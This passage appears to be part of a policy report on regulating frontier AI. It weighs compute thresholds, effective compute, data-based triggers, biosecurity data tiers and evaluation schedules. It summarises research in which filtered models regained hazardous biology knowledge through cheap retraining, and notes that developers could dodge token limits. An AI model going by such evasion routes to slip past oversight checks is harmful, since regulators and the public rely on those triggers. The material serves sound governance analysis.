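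DeepSeek-V3 is an existing example of the problem. DeepSeek trained it in 2024 on 14.8 trillion tokens with 37 billion active parameters, using about 3.3×10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold. According to DeepSeek, it beat Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks. Meta had trained that model with more than 11 times as much compute and released it only five months earlier. Better data was only one cause, since DeepSeek-V3 also uses a mixture-of-experts architecture, unlike Llama 3.1 405B.

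A shortage of text may make this error more common. When a developer can't get much from a larger pretraining run, it has more reason to spend money on filtering, expert demonstrations and reinforcement learning, which improve a model's abilities while adding relatively few operations to the official total. The number added depends on what the law counts. Both the EU and California count reinforcement learning, and long runs can use a great deal of compute.

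### What effective compute corrects

Effective compute corrects both errors in principle because it is based on the finished model's performance. A developer trains a series of models with an older method, each with more compute than the last, and plots their loss against compute. It then measures the new model's loss and uses the curve to find how much compute the older method would have needed to match it. The developer doesn't have to estimate the value of repeated tokens or cleaner pages separately, because the loss already reflects both. A model trained on heavily repeated text has a higher loss than its raw compute would suggest, so its effective compute is lower. Training on better text reduces the loss and so raises effective compute.

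This applies to Anthropic's definition, which is based on performance. Google DeepMind's original approach of combining the inputs would have needed a correction for repetition, because the number of tokens processed is the same for one pass over 100 trillion tokens as for four passes over 25 trillion.

The measurement is very sensitive to small errors. When the text in the running example runs out, a fourfold increase in compute with unlimited text would lower the loss by only 0.012, from 1.752 to 1.740. If the developer's measurement or curve were off by 0.005 in either direction, the same improvement would look like anything from a twofold to an eightfold increase. Such an error is quite possible, because the developer has to extend the older method's curve far beyond the runs it was fitted to. Mlodozeniec and Frei found that equally good fits can differ by a factor of 14 or more in the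 compute they predict for a given loss.

The answer also depends on what the developer measures. In the experiment that used benchmark scores, six years of improvement in training text reduced the compute needed 12-fold, or almost two fourfold steps. Gundlach and colleagues, who measured loss, put the gain from better data at threefold or less, which is less than one step. Anthropic's plan to use a weighted mix of coding and science data was sensible, since those fields are closer to the dangers it worries about than average web text. But the company would have had to choose the weights, and a model could improve sharply in one field while the weighted average barely changed.

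The largest gap in these triggers is training done after pretraining, which now accounts for a growing share of improvement. Anthropic measured effective compute on pretrained models and used elapsed time to account for later training. No company has published a way to convert gains from reinforcement learning into a multiple of pretraining compute that holds across tasks. Such a multiple may not exist, because the same training can help a great deal with programming and hardly at all with chemistry.

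### The case for keeping compute lines

Despite these faults, a threshold set in raw compute has advantages that no measure of ability can match. It costs almost nothing to apply, and a developer can calculate the total compute before training begins. The Commission's guidelines accept estimates within 30% of the true figure. If software progress is 10-fold a year, an error of that size is equivalent to about six weeks of progress.

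Knowing a training run's total computing power in advance gives a developer time to book outside experts and strengthen security, and gives a regulator time to ask questions. A capability test can't give this notice because it requires a model to test. Capability tests can also be slow and inconclusive, whereas there is rarely any doubt about whether a training run used more than 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial of whether its models help people with dangerous biology, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

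Compute thresholds are most defensible as a first filter. They separate the handful of developers who should examine their models closely from the thousands who needn't, and leave the judgment about danger to a later stage. False alarms are tolerable in a first filter. If a developer crosses the threshold by training repeatedly on the same text, it has to do some paperwork and test a model that turns out to be unremarkable.

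Missing a dangerous model is much worse than flagging a harmless one, so better data is a more serious problem for these laws than scarce data. Lowering the thresholds as software improves would help, but if progress is 10-fold a year, a threshold that started at 10^26 FLOP would have to fall to 10^23 within three years to catch models with the same ability. The European Commission's guidelines already use 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, so a threshold that low would cover a large part of the industry and filter out little. The EU's power to designate individual models below its threshold is a better answer, if the Commission learns about them in time.

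## Triggers and forecasts that refer to training data

A compute threshold can miss a model whose ability comes from unusually good data. A few rules therefore mention training data, either as one factor for a regulator to weigh or as a reason to lower the compute threshold. No regulator is publicly known to have acted on any of them.

### Data in European and American rules

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can designate a model below the 10^25 FLOP threshold as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria in Annex XIII include the number of parameters, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, and the quality or size of the training dataset. The Annex mentions tokens as a way to measure dataset size but sets no threshold.

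A token count would have helped flag DeepSeek-V3, which had nearly as much training text as Llama 3.1 405B despite using far less compute. But it would also have flagged Llama 3 8B, a far weaker model with a training set of similar size. The Commission could distinguish these models only by weighing training set size together with other criteria, and Recital 111 in the Act's preamble calls for an overall assessment.

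Data seems to be a minor criterion in practice. In its published answers about the Act, the European Commission lists capability evaluations, the number of users, scalability and access to tools as examples of what it would consider. Its guidance on AI agents adds that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. The Commission does not appear to have designated any model because of its data. It could enforce these rules only from 2 August 2026, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice*, and the leading models already exceed the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

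The United States briefly had a more exact rule. *Executive Order 14110* (Biden, 2023) required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* explains that the threshold was 10^23 FLOP for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data", such as DNA or proteins. A model with 10 billion parameters would cross the lower threshold after training on 1.7 trillion tokens and the higher one after 1,700 trillion.

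The word "primarily" makes the rule depend on the share of biological data instead of the amount. Suppose a developer trains a general model with 10^25 FLOP and 40% of the training data is biological. The developer has used 4×10^24 FLOP on biological data, 40 times the lower threshold, but doesn't have to report the model. It would have to report a small model specialised in biology that used 2×10^23 FLOP.

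President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as defunct. No public record shows whether a developer ever reported a model under the lower threshold.

### Grading biological data by risk

Newer proposals would control the data. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, sort biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels by how much each type might help an AI model design a dangerous pathogen.

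| Level | Data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nearly all biological data | Open |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed, with logs of who uses what |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range, in viruses that could cause animal pandemics | Users prove their identity and credentials |
| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility, in viruses likely to infect people | Approval for each use, in a secure computing environment |
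| BDL-4 | Variants more transmissible, virulent or evasive than natural ones, in families that could cause human pandemics | Screening in advance |

In the secure environments, researchers run their programs where the data is held and take away only checked results. The operator could forbid them to export a model trained on the most hazardous material. A new Pathogen Data Board would write the rules and revise them regularly, and scientists would classify their data before collecting it. A regulator would therefore learn about a dangerous dataset before anyone trained a model on it, which is earlier than it would through a compute threshold.

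Tracking training data suits biology better than most subjects. A post on a National Academies report, *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), describes data as the leading indicator of new AI capabilities in the field, and good datasets as scarce outside areas such as protein sequences. Producing new datasets requires expensive experiments and expertise, so there are relatively few places to watch.

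Bloomfield and colleagues criticise earlier American policies for asking scientists whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious. They say people apply such a vague standard inconsistently, but their own tiers use the same phrase. They acknowledge that the board would have to replace it with lists of virus families, data types and quantities.

The proposal also covers only new data, since nobody can withdraw data that is already public. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises the opposite worry, that controls could keep scientists from data they urgently need. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions during a significant outbreak. The first weeks would still be difficult, because scientists need to share sequences to find out whether an outbreak is significant.

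More than 100 researchers have endorsed controls on a narrow band of biological data, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, who proposed the data levels, also made their case in *Science*, in *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026). NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) grades AI tools, rather than data, by risk. Judd's *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (2026) proposes managed access to American biological data, partly to make it more useful to researchers. None of these proposals has become law.

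### Whether missing data means missing ability

A trigger based on data is useful only if a model trained without certain data lacks the related ability. Biology models trained this way often do lack it. Bloomfield and colleagues cite ESM3, which generates proteins, and Evo 2, which was trained on genomes. The developers of both left out data on certain viruses, and both models did worse on tasks involving those viruses. But when some of Bloomfield's coauthors trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans, it got better at predicting other such viruses and at spotting coronavirus variants that escape immunity.

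In *Deep Ignorance*, the most careful test on language models, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents about dangerous biology. Their simplest filter removed any document that contained at least two blocklisted terms, such as "pathogen". It removed about 8% of the documents in the main training set and 9% in a smaller, higher-quality set used at the end of training.

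The team measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on harmless facts related to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original set, so the team removed questions that other models could guess from the answer choices alone. They also tested a format in which the model judges each answer separately. In that format, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance. Their scores in other subjects did not appear to drop.

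The missing knowledge was also hard to restore. The researchers trained the finished models on up to 305 million tokens of related scientific text, and the filtered models resisted this far better than models with safeguards added after training. But each attack took only about 17 hours on two chips and about 1.3×10^19 FLOP, which is less than a thousandth of the compute used to train the model and too little to reach any compute threshold. O'Brien and colleagues think attackers would find it harder to collect good text, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

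Filtering the training data did not stop models from answering well when they were given a passage that contained the answer, so a model with a search tool could make up for much of what it had never learned. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of a dangerous topic, did stop models from using the passage. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both retrained a model and gave it the passage.

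Moonshot AI's experience with hacking skills was less encouraging. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a version of Kimi K3 with much more training after pretraining. Before releasing it, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports how the versions performed on the company's test of exploiting real software flaws.

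| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the hacking material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot removed security data at two later stages of training but kept general coding tasks. The extra training raised the score by 57 points, and removing the hacking material reduced that gain by fewer than 10 points. More than 80% of the improvement therefore came from something else, probably general programming practice. The model may still have learned about security during pretraining, so the result doesn't show how a model trained without any security text would perform.

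The difference between the two cases makes sense. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that appears in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing toxic text. Finding a flaw in a program draws on the same skills as fixing one, and models learn those skills from millions of ordinary files. Some dangerous abilities in biology may also rest on general skill. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that their data levels would need revision if models can generalise well from plain sequence data.

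A regulator should therefore treat dangerous training data as a reason to test a model, but should not skip the test just because such data is absent.

### Forecasting when a model will reach the next tier

Developers who sign the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) must estimate, for each risk they divide into tiers, when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on forecasts made with other developers, but they must explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

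When developers analyse a risk under the Code, they gather background information, which can include forecasts of data availability, algorithmic efficiency, compute use and energy use. The Code also requires quick evaluations at trigger points during a model's life. Its examples of trigger points include time, training compute and stages of development, but not data. The list is open-ended, so a developer could add a data trigger if it justified the choice.

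Anthropic attempted a related prediction with its sixfold safety buffer, which it later dropped. METR (2025) has since published an example framework for a hypothetical developer, based mainly on the Code. It includes estimates of when models may reach higher tiers, along with evaluation triggers and safety margins. Companies can adapt it as a template, but it does not commit any of them to these measures.

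A data estimate affects such a forecast through the value of extra compute and the pace of software progress. Suppose a developer judges that it needs 30 times its current effective compute to reach the next tier. The table assumes that each year compute grows 4.5-fold and software progress is 3-fold, and it uses the published Chinchilla constants for the diminishing value of larger models. In the last row, software progress falls to 1.46-fold a year, the illustrative rate for improvements in model recipes alone.

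| Assumption about text | Time to the next tier |
|---|---|
| It never runs out | 16 months |
| It runs out in a year | 16 months |
| It has already run out | 18 months |
| It has already run out, and gains from better data stop | 29 months |

The exhaustion date hardly matters here, because larger models keep improving for a while on the same text. The assumption about better data matters far more, so a developer that carefully counted web pages for its forecast but simply extrapolated past software progress would have focused on the less important input.

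The 30-fold figure is a weak point, because nobody can use effective compute to calculate when a model will be able to help someone make a weapon. A developer should publish the range that different assumptions produce and revise it after each round of tests. Under the Code, developers must reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months once a model is on the market, and sooner if they have reason to think a framework is no longer adequate.

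### Designing a trigger around data

A workable trigger needs five parts:

1. Something to observe. The developer should be able to measure it before or during training, and somebody else should be able to check it. Possible choices are the number of unique tokens, the presence of listed hazardous data, or the amount of compute that a new data recipe saves.
2. A level. It should be far enough below the point of concern to allow for measurement error and for the time that tests take.
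3. An action. "Review the risks" is too vague. The rule should name the tests, the people who see the results, and what the developer may not do until the tests are complete.
4. A checker. The team that wants to finish the training run shouldn't decide whether the run has crossed the level.
5. A review date. Better methods will make almost any fixed level out of date, so somebody has to be responsible for changing it.

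Bloomfield and colleagues draw lessons from biology research that apply to choosing a checker. They want a neutral body, deadlines for its decisions and a way to appeal. They also want the same rules for private companies as for scientists with government grants, since American policies have often bound only the grant recipients.

The action can start small. A report from the EU's Joint Research Centre (JRC) recommends evaluating models in tiers and reserving the most rigorous and expensive tests for those that seem to need them. The Code of Practice similarly uses quick automated tests at trigger points, followed by a full assessment when the results warrant one.

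In a hypothetical case, a developer last evaluated a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, and its policy requires new tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute. Its next run will use 2×10^27 FLOP over 100 days. If the trigger counted only operations, the measured increase would be twofold, and the developer would wait until the end of training to test the model.

But the developer has also improved its data recipe, with better filtering and rewritten pages. It trains a series of small models and finds that the old recipe needs 2.5 times as much compute to reach the same performance. The total increase is 2 × 2.5, or fivefold, which is past the fourfold step. If the run uses compute at a steady rate, it will reach that step after four-fifths of its compute, on day 80. The developer therefore has to move the evaluation earlier, into the training run.

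The estimate of 2.5 is uncertain, because it comes from small models. If the plausible range is 1.8 to 3.5, the date moves a lot:

| The new recipe is worth | Total increase | Run passes the fourfold step |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2-fold | Not in this run |
| 1.8 times the compute | 3.6-fold | Not in this run |
| 2.5 times | 5-fold | Day 80 |
| 3.5 times | 7-fold | Day 57 |

Under a cautious policy, the developer would use the top of the range and run quick automated tests on day 57. Testing too early has little downside, and the developer can repeat the tests on day 80. It would then run a full evaluation before anyone at the company used the model for other work. A separate team would rerun some of the small comparisons, and the company would review the fourfold level after six months or whenever it changed the recipe again.

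The developer would reach the same decision even if it had run out of text. Based on the published Chinchilla constants, doubling compute by training a larger model on the same text would count as about a 1.9-fold increase. With the new recipe, the total would be 4.8-fold, which is still past the step.

### Whether a shortage justifies fewer tests

Some developers may argue that they can test less often because of a coming shortage of training text. Evaluations are expensive, and retesting a nearly unchanged model reveals little. Each fourfold increase in effective compute takes longer once text runs out, so a fixed schedule would produce more and more of these uninformative tests. Anthropic has already lengthened its testing interval once, to protect the quality of its tests.

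However, the argument only covers progress from larger pretraining runs, not gains from later training or better tools. A data shortage also gives every developer a strong reason to look for a substitute, and finding one that works could bring a sudden gain after a slow period. Surprises might therefore become more likely even if average progress slows.

Relying on past forecasts would also have been risky. Epoch AI's first projection was that high-quality text would run out in 2024. A company that relaxed its testing that year would have done so just as reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning began to appear.

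Longer intervals between tests also let sudden gains go undetected for longer. If a gain is equally likely at any time, a company that tests every three months will discover it after six weeks on average, while one that tests every six months will take three months. Testing half as often halves the company's testing costs but leaves people exposed to an untested ability for twice as long.

There is a better case for basing the interval between tests on measured progress than on an expected data shortage, because the shortage is a guess about future progress and a company can measure actual progress directly. A company could reasonably lengthen the interval after two or three rounds of testing in which finished models, with their post-training and tools, had barely improved on dangerous tasks. It should still set a maximum interval and test immediately after a major change in method.

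### How data triggers fail

Secrecy is the most obvious problem. Moonshot gave no information about training data or compute when it launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, as Maier notes. Leading American companies don't publish their token counts either, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a model had passed a training-data threshold. Regulators can get more information. *Overview of the Code of Practice* says that developers who sign the EU's Code keep a standard form that covers their datasets. But the requirement excludes free, open-source models that pose no systemic risk. A regulator checking whether an open-source model below the compute threshold is dangerous would want to see its training data before deciding that it poses no such risk.

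Even published token counts may not be comparable. A developer that switches from a tokenizer averaging 4 bytes per token to one averaging 5 cuts its count by 20% without removing any text. The problem is worse in biology. Three DNA letters code for one amino acid, so if each letter or amino acid is one token, a gene has three times as many tokens as the protein it codes for. A rule could avoid some of these problems by counting unique bytes and listing human and synthetic text separately, but it would still count a byte of spam the same as a byte of a chemistry paper.

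Developers could also stay under a token limit without necessarily making the model safer. They could train on the same text repeatedly, since extra passes don't count toward a limit on unique tokens, or they could leave facts out of training and let the model search for them later.

A trigger based on training data would fail most seriously after a sudden gain in data efficiency. Suppose a regulator requires extra tests for any model trained on more than 50 trillion unique tokens. If the 2.29-fold gain that Kim and colleagues estimated for better regularization held at this scale, a developer could match the capability of an ordinary run on 100 trillion tokens with 44 trillion, and its model would not trigger the extra tests.

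The Code of Practice offers a partial remedy by requiring a developer to reassess its framework when it expects a material change in its methods to make a model's risks unacceptable. The developer may not foresee this in time, because a method that works in small runs can help much less, or much more, in a large one. If the developer then publishes the method, others can use it too, and the regulator would have to lower the trigger level for all of them at once.
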